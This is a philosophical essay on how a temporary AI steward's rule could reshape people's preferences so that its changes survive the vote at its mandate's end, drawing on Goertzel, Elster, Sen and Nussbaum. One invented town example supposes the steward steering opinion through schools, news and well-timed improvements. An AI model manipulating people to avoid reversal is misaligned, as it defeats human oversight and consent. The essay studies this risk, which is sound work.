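# How an AI steward's changes can outlast its mandate by reshaping what people want

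## A steward's mandate and the decision at its end

A temporary AI steward is an AI system to which a society gives wide authority for a fixed time, for the society's own benefit. Its mandate is this authority, along with the limits and end date placed on it. When the mandate ends, people decide which of the steward's changes to keep and which to undo. This choice is the reversal decision. Nobody has built such a system, but writers on the risks of advanced AI have proposed similar ones since at least 2011, mostly as a way for humanity to get through a dangerous period of technological change without permanently giving up control.

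Much of the proposal's appeal comes from the end date. Those who install a steward may misjudge its goals or its competence, and a date on which people can review its changes and reverse them limits the harm. The end date also means that the society has handed over its authority only temporarily and can take it back. Both protections depend on the people who make the reversal decision. A steward in office for decades would influence schooling, work, news and the layout of towns, all of which shape people's tastes and opinions. The people who began the mandate (the earlier society) and the people who decide whether to reverse its changes (the later society) could therefore want quite different things. The later society might leave every change in place even though nobody had forced or defrauded it.

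### Goertzel's AI Nanny

AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave an early and unusually explicit version of this idea in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He imagined a machine somewhat more intelligent than people that had access to worldwide surveillance and controlled a huge force of robots. Its job would be to restrain dangerous technologies while humanity worked out how to bring about a good "Singularity", the point at which machines far smarter than people begin to drive progress.

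Goertzel's case rests on five premises: (1) it is not feasible to halt the advance of technology; (2) as technology advances, individuals and small groups can do more and more damage with less and less intelligence and money; (3) humans become less and less able to monitor what everyone is building; (4) a Nanny would be significantly easier to build than an AI that reliably produces a good Singularity; and (5) a permanent or very long ban on new technologies is undesirable. He regards the first four as empirical and likely, and the fifth as a value judgement. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two other writers on AI risk, disputed the fourth. According to *Nanny AI*, an encyclopedia entry by TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg on the forum LessWrong, they suggested that a safe Nanny would require solving most of the problems that a fully trustworthy superhuman AI poses.

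The end date comes from the fifth premise. A nanny leaves once the children have grown up, and Goertzel's machine has a built-in goal to cede control of the world within 200 years (a number he calls somewhat arbitrary). It cedes control to a more intelligent AI, not to voters, and people can't call the arrangement off during the term. Someone might spot a fatal flaw shortly after launch, when it would be too late to undo the mistake, and Goertzel's whole answer to this worry is "Oops." If the hard problems remain unsolved after 200 years, he suggests relaunching the Nanny for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a new condition for ceding control that humans or the Nanny had thought of. The decision to relaunch is the nearest thing in his design to a reversal decision. He doesn't say who would make it, but whoever did would have lived under the Nanny for a very long time, most likely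 from birth. In a later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he also allows for a Nanny that holds off the Singularity forever.

Goertzel's second safeguard is a strong inhibition against acts whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about the act in advance. The Nanny therefore has to predict how people would react to the results before it acts. Goertzel does not specify how many people make a strong majority, or whether the reactions that count are those of people alive at launch or those of people alive when the Nanny acts. The second reading seems more natural, and it means that what the safeguard permits changes as opinion changes. Suppose that 70 in 100 people would object to the Nanny's taking over all schools, so it refrains. Over the next twenty years it does things that hardly anyone minds, such as lending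 schools its teacher robots, which Goertzel lists among the machines it controls. The robots teach well, parents get used to them, and now only 30 in 100 people would object to the takeover. The inhibition has worked as designed at every step, but it now permits a takeover that most people would have opposed in the first year.

Goertzel could reply that changing people's minds is itself an act with a result, so the inhibition forbids it if a strong majority would oppose having their opinions moved. That would probably stop a deliberate campaign of persuasion, at least if the Nanny predicted its effects accurately. It does much less about changes of mind that are by-products of acts people welcome, and much of the Nanny's assigned work consists of such acts. The Nanny is supposed to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of basic goods, and it is hard to imagine a population's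 values surviving all that unchanged. Goertzel also wants the Nanny to listen to thoughtful people who think it has misread its goals, but this has the same weakness because the Nanny would have helped to educate them.

He ends by telling readers who dislike the idea that they "may enjoy it tremendously when it comes to pass". He may well be right, but he does not address the separate question of whether their enjoyment would count in the Nanny's favour.

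Online discussion of AI governance has since produced a version closer to ordinary politics, in which an AI guardian serves a fixed term as a branch of a world government. At the end of the term, people would reassess the guardian and could elect a different model or drop the arrangement. Assis, an independent researcher writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, has worked out the legal rules in more detail, for a far shorter term. His scheme is modelled on the Roman dictatorship, which gave one person concentrated power for the length of a crisis. A "warden", who may be an AI, holds emergency authority for exactly 72 hours and cannot extend the term or issue directives that outlive it. No act of government can go ahead unless a way to reverse it has been worked out beforehand. Assis wants these constraints to make the warden's virtue irrelevant.

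His rules cover actions, but they don't address a population that has changed its mind by the time it could use the rollback. This hardly matters over 72 hours, but could matter a great deal over thirty or two hundred years.

### Hard and soft entrenchment

Political theorists call change that resists reversal "entrenchment". Starr (2019), in *Entrenchment*, describes much of present-day politics as a struggle to bring about change that opponents will find difficult to undo. Speaking to Paul DiMaggio in *Democracy's Long Game*, Starr contrasted this with ordinary politics, where one government raises a budget, the next cuts it, and the losers can try again later. He uses the term neutrally, applying it to the rule of law as much as to privilege. Krammer's review of the book, *Entrenchment, Wealth, Power, and the Constitution of Democratic Societies*, describes the mechanisms Starr proposes.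 People may entrench a rule deliberately, for instance by writing it into a constitution. A policy may generate feedback that reinforces it. Cultural entrenchment works through embedded beliefs and practices, social ties and existing institutions.

It helps to divide a steward's lasting changes by what keeps them from being reversed. In hard entrenchment, a change persists because undoing it is impossible, forbidden, or very difficult or expensive. In soft entrenchment, it persists because the steward's rule has changed the people who could undo it, so that they do not want to or do not see why they should.

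Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, describe the most extreme version of the hard form. They consider what becomes feasible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They conclude that people could then set up an institution that pursues a chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The institution would keep the values in digital minds, which can judge new situations that a written text doesn't cover. It would hold many copies in many places, since the chance that random damage corrupts most of them falls exponentially as their number grows. Individual AI systems might still drift as they learn, so the institution could start up a freshly reset copy for each hard decision, or put the question to many copies with slightly different backgrounds and follow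 the majority. With uncontested economic and military power, it could also watch everyone else closely enough to keep a rival from arising. These are claims about feasibility. They say little about how likely anyone is to build such an institution, and they admit that they cannot rule out every source of drift.

People living under that institution could loathe it and be unable to do anything about it, so it is a clear case of the hard form. The border with the soft form is less clear, and this causes difficulty when Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in. They avoid the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, a condition in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change, because it depends on who has the ability to change what. That is difficult to settle for beings whose makers built them to disprefer certain changes. Their own definition is based on prediction,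 and counts a feature as locked in once far fewer outcomes than before remain at all likely. They concede that it does not distinguish a rash decision to fix somebody's current best guess from a thoughtful society that stays open to argument but has already reflected so much that it will probably not change its mind.

Legal scholars have run into the same difficulty with ordinary legislation. In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, Levinson and Sachs (2015) start by defining entrenchment broadly, as anything that makes political change more difficult than it otherwise would (or should) be. Some barriers are formal, such as a supermajority rule, and others are functional. To illustrate the functional kind, Levinson and Sachs borrow the example of a legislature that wants to keep bicycles out of a park but cannot pass an unrepealable ban. It can replace the concrete paths with gravel, so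 that a later legislature has to pay to bring the cyclists back. Both kinds of barrier count as hard entrenchment here.

Levinson and Sachs then consider Social Security, the American public pension. If it survives only because voters have always wanted it, they would not call it entrenched, any more than the law against murder. But it could also survive because people who lived under it learned that compulsory saving served them better than they had expected, or because workers came to see their contributions as a debt the government owes them. Levinson and Sachs grant that such shifts in preference could count as entrenchment, but for their own purposes they don't count them, and they treat the formation of preferences as a black box. Their benchmark for a well-functioning democracy is whatever the present majority wants, however it came to want it.

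There are good reasons to leave out how preferences form. Nearly every public decision changes what people later want, and a concept that covers every school and every popular policy distinguishes very little. Levinson and Sachs worry that even their narrower category has no clear edge. The omission may also do little harm for a legislature that sits for a few years and faces opponents and a free press. But when a steward holds office for decades and influences nearly everything, how preferences form may decide the outcome. It is better to examine that process and to use "soft entrenchment" as neutrally as Starr uses his own word. Calling a change softly entrenched then explains why it persists without judging it. Whether the people concerned have also given the change their genuine endorsement, meaning acceptance that carries authority as evidence or as consent, is a separate question.

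### The town that kept the steward's allocation

In an invented example, a steward takes office for a 30-year term and early on replaces elected town councils with its own allocation of land and budgets. In one town of 100 adults, 65 would want the councils back at the start. When the mandate ends, the town votes, and 80 of its 100 adults choose to keep the steward's allocation. They are free to choose otherwise, since they could restore the councils quickly and cheaply, the steward would comply, and the count is honest. The example deliberately leaves out hard entrenchment, and on the definition that Levinson and Sachs adopt, it involves no entrenchment at all. Goertzel's inhibition might not have saved the councils even in the first year, because 65 objectors fall just short of a strong majority if that means two-thirds.

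Many of the 100 voters are not the people who lost the councils. If adulthood begins at 18, every voter under 48 became an adult under the steward, and those under 30 have never lived without it. So the swing may come partly from people changing their minds and partly from the deaths of people who remembered council meetings.

At least four different histories could have led to the vote. Perhaps the town learned from experience. The councils had been slow and prone to favouritism, the steward's allocation brought cheaper housing and buses that ran on time, and people who had expected to resent it compared the two and changed their minds.

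People may instead have adjusted their wishes to what seemed possible. For years the councils looked gone for good, and petitions failed. Missing them was painful and did no good, so people stopped wanting them, and still did not want them when the vote made it possible to bring them back. Philosophers call a preference that people form or change in response to what is available an adaptive preference, though they disagree about when it is a defect.

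In a third history, the AI steered them. It chose which stories about the old councils reached the schools and the local news, favouring those about corruption, and timed a round of park improvements for the last spring before the vote. It could have done all this without lying. A steward that stands to gain from a vote to keep its work would have a motive to do so.

It is also possible that people in the town no longer know what councils did. The ballot paper offers "restoration of the council", which most voters under 48 associate with people arguing about drains. They have never gone to a meeting and got a decision changed, so they cannot picture what they would be getting back. They have nothing against councils, and nobody talked them out of wanting one, but they vote for the arrangement they know.

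A real town would probably contain voters of all these kinds, and the proportions could decide the result. If 31 of the 80 people who voted to keep the allocation did so only because of the steering, and would otherwise have wanted the councils, then without the steering the town would have restored the councils by 51 votes to 49. Asking people for their reasons would not easily reveal those proportions. A woman who gave up on the councils decades ago, or who only ever heard about the corrupt ones, can sincerely give the same answer as a neighbour who learned from experience that the steward's allocation works better.

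## Elster: wants that shrink to fit the available options

The woman who gave up on the councils decades ago illustrates the central problem of *Sour Grapes* (1983), by the social theorist Jon Elster. In many theories of social choice, the best choice is the one that most satisfies the wants of the people concerned. Elster asks in the title chapter why wants should have this role when "individual wants themselves may be shaped by a process that preempts the choice". If people stop wanting what they cannot have, whoever sets their options also shapes their wants to some extent, and a later choice that follows those wants confirms the earlier decision about what to offer them.

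Elster directs the question at utilitarianism, here the view that the right choice is the one that best satisfies people's wants. In *Sour Grapes – Utilitarianism and the Genesis of Wants* (1982), an earlier version of the chapter, he adds that every variety of the theory faces this question. In a preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book, the philosopher Richard Holton separates two complaints. One is that the theory may give no guidance, because people whose wants adapt without limit will end up satisfied whatever anyone does. The other is that satisfying an adapted want doesn't seem good enough. The fox in Elster's example would have been better off with the grapes, however well he coped without them.

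Holton's first complaint applies to a steward. If a town could adapt to any allocation of land within thirty years, it would end up equally content whichever allocation the steward had picked, so its contentment would not be evidence that the steward had picked well.

### The fox and the grapes

The example comes from Aesop, and Elster quotes La Fontaine's version. A starving fox sees ripe red grapes high on a trellis and wants to eat them, but he can't reach them. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes the discomfort of wanting something he believes he can't have as cognitive dissonance, a clash between attitudes, and says he reacts to it unconsciously. He lowers his opinion of the grapes, saying they are too green and fit only for louts. The discomfort disappears and he can walk away content. La Fontaine ends by asking whether this wasn't better than complaining.

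The fox thinks he doesn't want the grapes because they are sour, but he thinks they are sour because he can't reach them. A utilitarian who asked him would conclude that keeping him from the grapes did him no harm. But Elster points out that it is difficult to justify the exclusion by citing a preference it produced.

Holton notes that the fable is a slightly inaccurate illustration. The fox believes the grapes are sour when they aren't, so he has made a factual mistake. He could instead have stopped wanting them, or come to want not to eat them, without making any mistake. The town could contain both sorts of people. One man believes that the old councils took bribes, and he might learn from the archives that they didn't. His neighbour believes nothing false about the councils but has stopped caring about them, so she has no factual mistake to correct.

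Economists' standard model of choice does not account for either person. It describes someone by a set of feasible options and a ranking, and treats the two as independent. *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* (Mongin, 1991), an assessment of Elster's work, spells out one form of this independence, which is that a preference for x over y should not reverse merely because a third option z becomes possible. Social choice theory needs something similar. Elster (1986) explains that a society benefits from ranking all the alternatives, not just naming a winner, because there is usually some doubt about which of them are feasible. If the favourite turns out to be unavailable, the society can use the ranking to choose another. But a ranking can only serve this purpose if it stays the same when the available options change. A ranking that the town drew up while the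 councils were impossible may be a poor guide to what the town would want once they were possible.

### Learning, precommitment and manipulation

Learning from experience is one of several kinds of preference change that look like sour grapes from the outside, because the person ends up preferring what she has. But someone who learns has tried the steward's allocation, found that the buses run on time, and would have reached the same opinion if the councils had been available all along. In the town, learning can explain the preferences only of people who have lived under both arrangements, which no voter under 48 has done as an adult.

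Precommitment reverses the order, because the agent changes his own options to protect the preferences he already has. Ulysses did this when he had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. A society that installed a steward for a fixed term would be precommitting itself, especially if people could not call the steward off early, as they cannot in Goertzel's design. Mongin points out that precommitment and adaptation often interfere with each other, because closing off an option on purpose can set off an adaptation that nobody chose. He cites two of Elster's examples, marriage and a soldier who asks to be sent to the front. The soldier may only want to be where the fighting is, or he may also hope that being there will make him brave, in which case he is using adaptation to change his own character. The founders of a steward's mandate would probably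 be more like people who marry than like Ulysses, because they would give up certain options for thirty years and much of the later change in their wants would be unplanned.

Manipulation requires somebody else who wants the change, whereas the fox's own mind makes him stop wanting the grapes without anyone else intending it. Similarly, a steward could close the councils for honest administrative reasons, with no view about how people should feel, and the town could still stop missing them. Evidence that a steward never tried to influence anyone therefore doesn't rule out adaptation. A steward that understood adaptation could also use it to manipulate people, by withholding an option so that they would stop asking for it. The psychological process in each townsperson would be the same, but the steward would bear a different responsibility for it.

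Elster also recognises the opposite tendency, counteradaptive preference, in which people want things more because they cannot have them. Some townspeople would presumably want the councils more once they were abolished, and would vote to restore them for a reason no better than the fox's.

### Character planning and where to draw the line

Character planning is the hardest kind of change to separate from sour grapes. In character planning, a person sees that her options are limited and deliberately shapes her wants to fit them. Elster associates it with Stoic and Buddhist philosophy and thinks it can be perfectly compatible with autonomy, which for wants is roughly what good judgement is for beliefs. In his preface, however, he writes that his earlier work applied the idea too enthusiastically, and that it is hubris to think one can be the master of one's soul. A townsman, for example, can't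 become content with the steward's allocation just by deciding to be.

Elster describes two ways in which adaptation tends to differ from planning. Adaptation tends to change wants more than the situation requires, whereas a planner can aim to match her wants exactly to what is possible. Adaptation also usually lowers the value people place on what is out of reach, whereas planning tends to raise the value they place on what is within reach. In the town, a planner might learn to enjoy the steward's parks while still thinking that the councils were a good institution. A neighbour who has adapted might come to despise all councils, even in towns that never had a steward.

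These marks are hard to use. Suppose a voter would rate the councils at 6 and the steward's allocation at 4. The allocation wins by one point whether she downgrades the councils to 3 or upgrades the allocation to 7, so her vote and the strength of her preference are the same in both cases. Mongin notes more generally that ordinary utility theory has no absolute zero, so it cannot easily express the difference between one option going down and another going up. A third option whose rating has stayed the same would help. If she has always rated a town manager appointed by the region at 5, she ranks the manager first after downgrading the councils and last after upgrading the allocation. But this works only if thirty years under a steward did not change her opinion of town managers. Mongin adds that Elster's claim about overshooting lacks a test, and that mixed cases would complicate one. For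 example, a soldier who has himself sent to the front and becomes too indifferent to danger is not evidence for or against the claim, because he was both planning and adapting.

In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ben Colburn (2011) thinks it would be uncharitable to treat these marks as Elster's definition. He finds three other ways of distinguishing adaptation from character planning in Elster's work and argues that they don't coincide. Elster calls adaptation a "purely causal process" and says people plan their character through conscious strategy. But planning has causes too, unless planners are exempt from the laws that govern everything else, so the presence of causes can't be what distinguishes the two.

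Elster also says that adaptation happens without the person being aware of it. Colburn accepts that this matters but thinks it cannot be the whole defect, because most wants form unconsciously. Hardly anyone deliberately cultivates a wish to eat or sleep, and a theory that treated hunger as a threat to autonomy would be far too strict.

Elster's remaining contrast is that drives shape the fox's wants, while meta-preferences, or wants about what to want, shape the planner's. Colburn uses two cases to show that this contrast doesn't always line up with the previous one, between unconscious and conscious processes. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman described a wife raised to be obedient, who wants to have only obedient wants. This meta-preference leads her to suppress, without noticing, her wish not to wash the dishes. In the other case, someone who is constantly and powerfully hungry consciously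 cultivates a taste for cheap food so that she can eat more, but her motive is an ordinary appetite rather than a meta-preference. So whether the wife counts as adapting or as planning depends on which of Elster's two contrasts one applies.

This matters beyond terminology because a case like the wife's could arise in the town. A young man who learned at school that good citizens do not long for factions may want not to want the councils, and may quietly suppress an occasional wish for them. On the meta-preference reading, he is planning his character. Colburn observes that the wife's desire to be obedient may itself be an adaptation to the few options open to an independent-minded woman, and the young man's wish to be a good citizen may likewise be an adaptation to a town without politics.

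Colburn finds a deeper gap in Elster's account of why adaptation is bad. Elster says that it undermines autonomy, but he defines autonomy as a "mere residual", whatever is left after removing the wants that irrational mechanisms have shaped. One can't identify those mechanisms without already knowing what autonomy is. To fill the gap, Colburn asks whether the explanation of a preference has to stay hidden from the person who holds it.

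Bovens (1992), in *Sour Grapes and Character Planning*, tries to distinguish the two by whether they leave a person with coherent preferences, as character planning does and sour grapes does not. The fox still likes ripe red grapes in general but does not want these, though they are ripe and red. He has changed his mind about the particular case without changing his general reasons. A character planner takes longer because he revises those reasons too, perhaps by coming to care less about sweetness. One advantage of this test is that an interviewer could apply it. If a townswoman wants a say in how her tennis club, her workplace and her children's school are run, but doesn't mind having none in how the town is run, the interviewer could ask her to explain the difference.

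Colburn sets this proposal aside, following the philosopher David Zimmerman. Zimmerman's *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building* (2003) objects that it wrongly focuses on the content of preferences and so misses some important variants of adaptation. For instance, a fox could persuade himself that all red grapes are sour. His preferences would then be fully consistent, but he would be further from the truth than before. This matters a great deal over a thirty-year term, because people have time to make their preferences consistent. The townswoman may eventually stop wanting a say at the tennis club too. The incoherence that Bovens looks for would be easiest to find soon after the councils closed, when hardly anyone needs to look for it, and hardest to find by the time of the vote.

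*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, a more recent account, also looks at reasons but identifies a different error, which is that people change what their reasons mean so that the reasons support the new preference. For example, a voter might have always said that residents should have a say in how the town is run. He used to mean a vote that could stop a road, and he now means a yearly questionnaire from the steward, yet he can truthfully report that his principles have not changed. This change in meaning could remain after the tidying-up that defeats Bovens's test, but detecting it would require some record of what he meant by the phrase thirty years earlier.

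Even when someone adjusts his wants consciously, that does not settle whether he approves of what the steward did. Zimmerman worries that Elster's view cannot distinguish character planning from self-abnegation, in which someone whose options have shrunk drastically sets out to get rid of the wants that make him unhappy. A man who loved council politics might train himself to feel nothing about it because caring hurts. He knows exactly what he is doing, but most people would still hesitate to call the result approval of the steward.

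### A defence of adapting

Breakey notes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few commentators are willing to dismiss adaptive preferences altogether, and some philosophers defend many of them as fully rational. Their defence starts from the fact that people's preferences ordinarily respond to past choices and present circumstances. A student with a poor ear stops wanting to be a concert pianist and throws herself into carpentry. A man who settles in a small town for his wife's job loses his taste for opera. Someone who insisted on wanting only what she would have wanted with unlimited options would be miserable and get little done. On this view, an adaptive preference gives its owner as good a reason to act as any other preference, unless she herself would reject it on reflection. The carpenter can look back at how she came to love carpentry and be glad of it, whereas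 the fox would presumably be embarrassed if someone explained to him what he had done.

I think the defence is right that the mere fact of adaptation condemns nothing.

The town's 80 votes don't lose their standing just because the voters got used to what they had. If getting used to one's circumstances were enough to discredit a preference, we would have to distrust the preferences of every immigrant and every parent.

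The test relies on the person's own standards of appraisal, which can also adapt. Friedman's obedient wife would, on reflection, approve of her obedience. The test also needs a rule about how much reflection is enough. A moment's thought is too little, since someone can reflect and still endorse circular preferences, but no one could obtain full information about every alternative. A moderate amount of reflection may be enough for a carpenter whose friends include musicians, but a 25-year-old voter who has only heard about councils from people who had given up on them could reflect for a week and still have no other account of councils to consider.

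### When the councils become possible again

When the steward's mandate ends, the councils become possible again, whereas the fox's grapes never come within reach. Elster's classification of preference changes, as Mongin restates it, separates reversible changes from irreversible ones, and Mongin singles out habit and learning as two irreversible cases. Someone who has learned that the steward's allocation works better will still know it after the mandate ends.

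Sour grapes, by contrast, should fade when the missing option becomes available. Mongin distinguishes preferences that depend on what is possible from preferences that depend on the state a person is in. A man who wants to be in Paris whenever he is in London, and in London whenever he is in Paris, could travel at any time, so his wants depend on his location and not his options. The fox's wants depend on his options, and Elster agrees with this reading. If a gardener leans a ladder against the trellis, nothing sustains the tension that made the fox downgrade the grapes, so he should start wanting them again. This is an inference from the mechanism, not an experimental result, but it matters a great deal for stewards, because a preference that exists only because the councils were impossible should weaken once the town can have them back, which is when the town votes. Sour grapes alone would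 then be a rather weak form of soft entrenchment.

A trusted end date might further weaken people's tendency to stop wanting what they can't have. The fox has no reason to expect that it will ever reach the grapes, but people who know that the councils can return in four years have less need to stop wanting them. The end date would have less effect on a woman who was 60 when a thirty-year mandate began, and even less on people under Goertzel's 200-year Nanny, since none of them would live to see it end.

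The reversion could also come too late. Suppose that a poll in the last year of the mandate finds 80 people in favour of keeping the allocation and 20 in favour of the councils, and that 40 of the 80 prefer the allocation only because of sour grapes. If all 40 revert by polling day, the town restores the councils by 60 votes to 40, but if only 20 do, it keeps the allocation by 60 to 40. Holton's distinction between the two foxes matters here as well. A fox who merely stopped wanting the grapes may want them again when he sees the ladder, but one who believes that they are sour has no reason to climb it and will go on believing so until he tastes one. The vote itself would not give anyone the experience of council government that could correct a similar belief about the councils.

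Elster's term covers both preferences that people change and preferences that they form in the first place. Only people who once wanted the councils can go back to wanting them, and many voters never did. Suppose that 40 of the 100 voters are 48 or older, and that 65 per cent of them, or 26 people, wanted the councils when the mandate began. Even if all 26 revert, the councils need another 25 votes for a majority, which must come from people who reached adulthood under the steward.

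Elster's formal work on autonomy has difficulty with the same people. Under one of his criteria, as Mongin describes it, someone is presumed autonomous if their favourite option is not feasible. A resident who said in the twentieth year that she would still rather have the councils, though she knew it was impossible, would meet this criterion. Another criterion, which Elster offers tentatively, excludes a person whose strict ranking of two options reverses when the set of available options changes. Mongin shows that the two criteria conflict in Elster's own example of the Industrial Revolution. People move from a preindustrial society to an industrial one, become able to imagine a fairer industrial society, and so think less of the one they have. They meet the first criterion because they now want something they cannot have, but they violate the second because their ranking of the two societies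 they have known has reversed.

Mongin also doubts that people can always evaluate something that is only logically possible. Elster's method requires preindustrial villagers to have a view of factory society before it exists. In the town, it would require a 25-year-old to have a view of councils that closed before she was born. She can tick a box, but her answer may mean little.

So if a steward's changes survive a free vote by a wide margin, something other than the fox's mechanism is probably helping to sustain them. It could be habit, an upbringing in which councils never came up, or the loss of the knowledge needed to run them. It could also be learning, which Mongin notes looks like habit from the outside. In his example, a farmer returns to the countryside after working in the city. He may have compared the two lives and chosen the better one, or he may be unable to do without the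 life he grew up with.

Sour grapes may still matter for how these more durable causes start. In the first years of a mandate, many adults remember the councils and resent losing them. As they adapt, they stop signing petitions and meeting in each other's kitchens to complain, and they have no particular reason to tell their children what a council meeting was like. Restoring the councils thirty years later might revive the parents' desire for them, but it would not create that desire in children who never heard that the councils had existed.

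## Sen and Nussbaum: adaptation to deprivation and an outside standard

Elster's fox wanted the grapes before he looked down on them, but a child who grows up without hearing of town councils has no earlier want to lose. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote about adaptation with people in a similar position in mind, chiefly poor women in India who had never known anything better. While Elster asks how a want came about, Sen and Nussbaum ask how the person is faring and look for a standard that does not depend on what she currently wants.

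### Contentment as a measure of how people fare

Sen objects to judging how well off people are by asking how satisfied they are, because people who have gone without something for most of their lives tend to accept it. They take pleasure in small things, stop wishing for what they will never get, and may report as much satisfaction as people who have far more. Nussbaum, in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, notes that Sen makes this argument especially about women who have adjusted to second-class status, and concludes from it that a policy aimed at satisfaction is biased towards the status quo. At the end of a steward's mandate, such a policy would therefore be biased towards whatever the steward has built.

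Some of Sen's evidence comes from health surveys. Sen (2002), in *Health*, contrasts patients' own view of their health with that of outside observers, and warns that self-reported illness can be extremely misleading. He compares the Indian states of Kerala and Bihar. People in Kerala lived much longer but reported considerably more illness. Bihar had few health services and low literacy, so people there had probably had less chance to learn which of their complaints a doctor would call an illness.

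Later evidence complicates this. In *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?*, Jyani, Prinja and colleagues (2023) described standard states of ill health to 2,311 adults in five Indian states and asked each person to choose between ten years in one of these health states and a shorter time in perfect health. They varied the shorter time until the person found the two equally good. Someone who reached that point at seven healthy years valued the health state at 7/10, or 0.7. If poverty made people more tolerant of ill health, poorer respondents should have given the same health states higher values. But wealth and schooling were not among the factors that made a difference, and people with ailments rated the health states as worse than healthy people did, when getting used to illness should have led them to rate the states as better.

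Jyani and colleagues conclude that a person's social position does not explain inequalities in self-reported illness. But their survey is a limited test of Sen's argument. It measured how people value a condition that an interviewer has just described to them, whereas people in Bihar may never have heard their condition described as an illness. It also left out 301 people who asked to be excluded because they had not understood the exercise. Sen's warning still seems sound, but it does not justify assuming that deprived people always report less trouble than they have.

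Sen looks instead at capabilities, meaning real opportunities to do or be something valuable. Money is also a poor substitute for these. A person in a wheelchair, for example, needs more resources than other people to get around equally well. For Sen, the opportunities that matter are those people have reason to value, which may differ from those they now value, and a reason has to survive critical scrutiny. People do this scrutinising themselves, so their opinions still count, but their present wants are only a starting point. In the town, Sen would care less about whether a mother is content with the steward's schools than about whether she could get a decision changed if she thought a new school was in the wrong place.

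*Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* (2009), which draws on a project about young people who had rejected higher education, adds a distinction between adapting the means to a good life and adapting its ends. A townsman cares about affordable housing and now thinks the steward provides it better than the councils did, so he has changed his mind only about means. His neighbour used to think that having a say was part of living well and no longer does, so she has changed one of her ends. Both vote to keep the allocation, but better information about housing could change only his vote.

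### Women who had never had the option

Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, accepts that any defence of universal standards goes against some of what people actually want. She thinks some existing preferences, including some that women hold about their own lives, are bad bases for social policy.

One of Nussbaum's cases comes from the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, where she talked with severely malnourished women in a village without reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme tried to make them aware of it. Afterwards they protested to the local government and asked for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, quotes Nussbaum's explanation of why women there did not object to having no electricity, teachers or buses: "that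 being the only way that they had known".

Nussbaum also describes individual women. Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln that didn't promote women and paid them less than men for heavier work. She didn't complain, and Nussbaum thought she had no sense of being wronged. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her.

The fox wanted the grapes, failed to reach them, and then decided it didn't want them, so offering it a ladder should revive the old desire. The village women had never tried to get clean water, and they needed to learn that it was possible before they could ask for it. The town's younger voters are more like the village women than the fox in this respect. The comparison is limited, though, because nearly everyone who hears about clean water can see why it would be good to have, whereas plenty of people who know all about town councils are indifferent to them.

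Nussbaum does not object to all adaptation. A child who wants to fly like a bird is better off giving up the wish. Nussbaum argues that distinguishing this child's case from that of the women in the village requires an account of what people have a right to expect in the central areas of their lives.

### The central capabilities

Nussbaum starts from the idea of a life worthy of human dignity and lists the ten capabilities it requires: life of a normal length; bodily health; bodily integrity; the use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason, which includes reflecting critically on how to live; affiliation with others; concern for other species; play; and control over one's environment. Control has a material side, such as holding property, and a political side, the ability to participate effectively in the political choices that govern one's life.

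A society falls short of full justice if it leaves any citizen below a threshold level of any of the ten capabilities, however rich it is. Governments may have to set priorities for a time, but a society that neglects one capability to promote the others has failed its people. This is true even if people mind the loss very little. Nussbaum observes that many citizens would pay very little for the right to vote, and that some would want to be paid to vote, while a motorcyclist might pay a great deal to ride without a helmet. She still regards the vote as a fundamental entitlement and riding without a helmet as trivial.

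People are entitled to the opportunity, but they may decline to use it. The Amish, a Christian community in the United States, think it wrong to take part in politics, but they can support everyone's right to vote. A formal right is not enough, however. As Terlazzo explains, Nussbaum distinguishes a basic capability, such as an infant's latent capacity for language, from the internal capability that develops through training. A combined capability requires both the internal capability and the outside conditions for exercising it, so a child who has never learned to read cannot use a book even if she has one. The town's voters could restore the outside conditions in an afternoon by voting to reopen the councils, but those who have never argued for a budget or read one would still lack much of the internal capability.

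Nussbaum gives informed desire a secondary role. What people want when they know their options and are free from fear and desperate need is some evidence that the list is right, and a society will have trouble keeping principles that its members don't want. The village women's demand for clean water, once they knew they could have it, is reassuring for both reasons. The list is also open to revision, and each society decides on the details. But the women's entitlement to water does not depend on whether they want it.

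Sen has declined to endorse a list. Nussbaum thinks this is because he respects democratic deliberation and wants people to settle such matters for themselves. She replies that praising freedom in general gives no guidance, because freedoms conflict. For example, a rich donor's freedom to fund campaigns reduces the worth of other people's votes. She also argues that Sen in effect already has a list, because he treats health, education and political liberty as non-negotiable. Their disagreement would make little practical difference in most countries, but it matters more after a steward's mandate, when the people left to decide on a list may have had no practice at deliberating.

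### Baber: constraint without a change of preference

The philosopher H. E. Baber thinks that most of the women in these stories wanted better lives all along. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, separates desire from preference. A desire, in the sense she thinks Nussbaum has in mind, is something a person feels, like a craving. A preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another given all the relevant information, which someone can have without feeling anything. If a student signs up for Spanish but would have picked Sanskrit had she heard of it, she prefers Sanskrit. On Baber's account, Jayamma has stopped fretting about a better job because fretting is unpleasant and useless, but she would take one if offered.

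In Baber's account, Vasanti most wanted a home without beatings, then a home with occasional beatings, and last of all no home and no beatings. She believed, with good reason, that only the last two were available, so she stayed with her husband. Her ranking was still the same when she learned that her family would take her back and left him. Baber contrasts her with the hostages in a 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm, who defended their captors. One of them begged the Swedish prime minister to let her leave with the robbers. Baber counts this as a real but rare change of preference.

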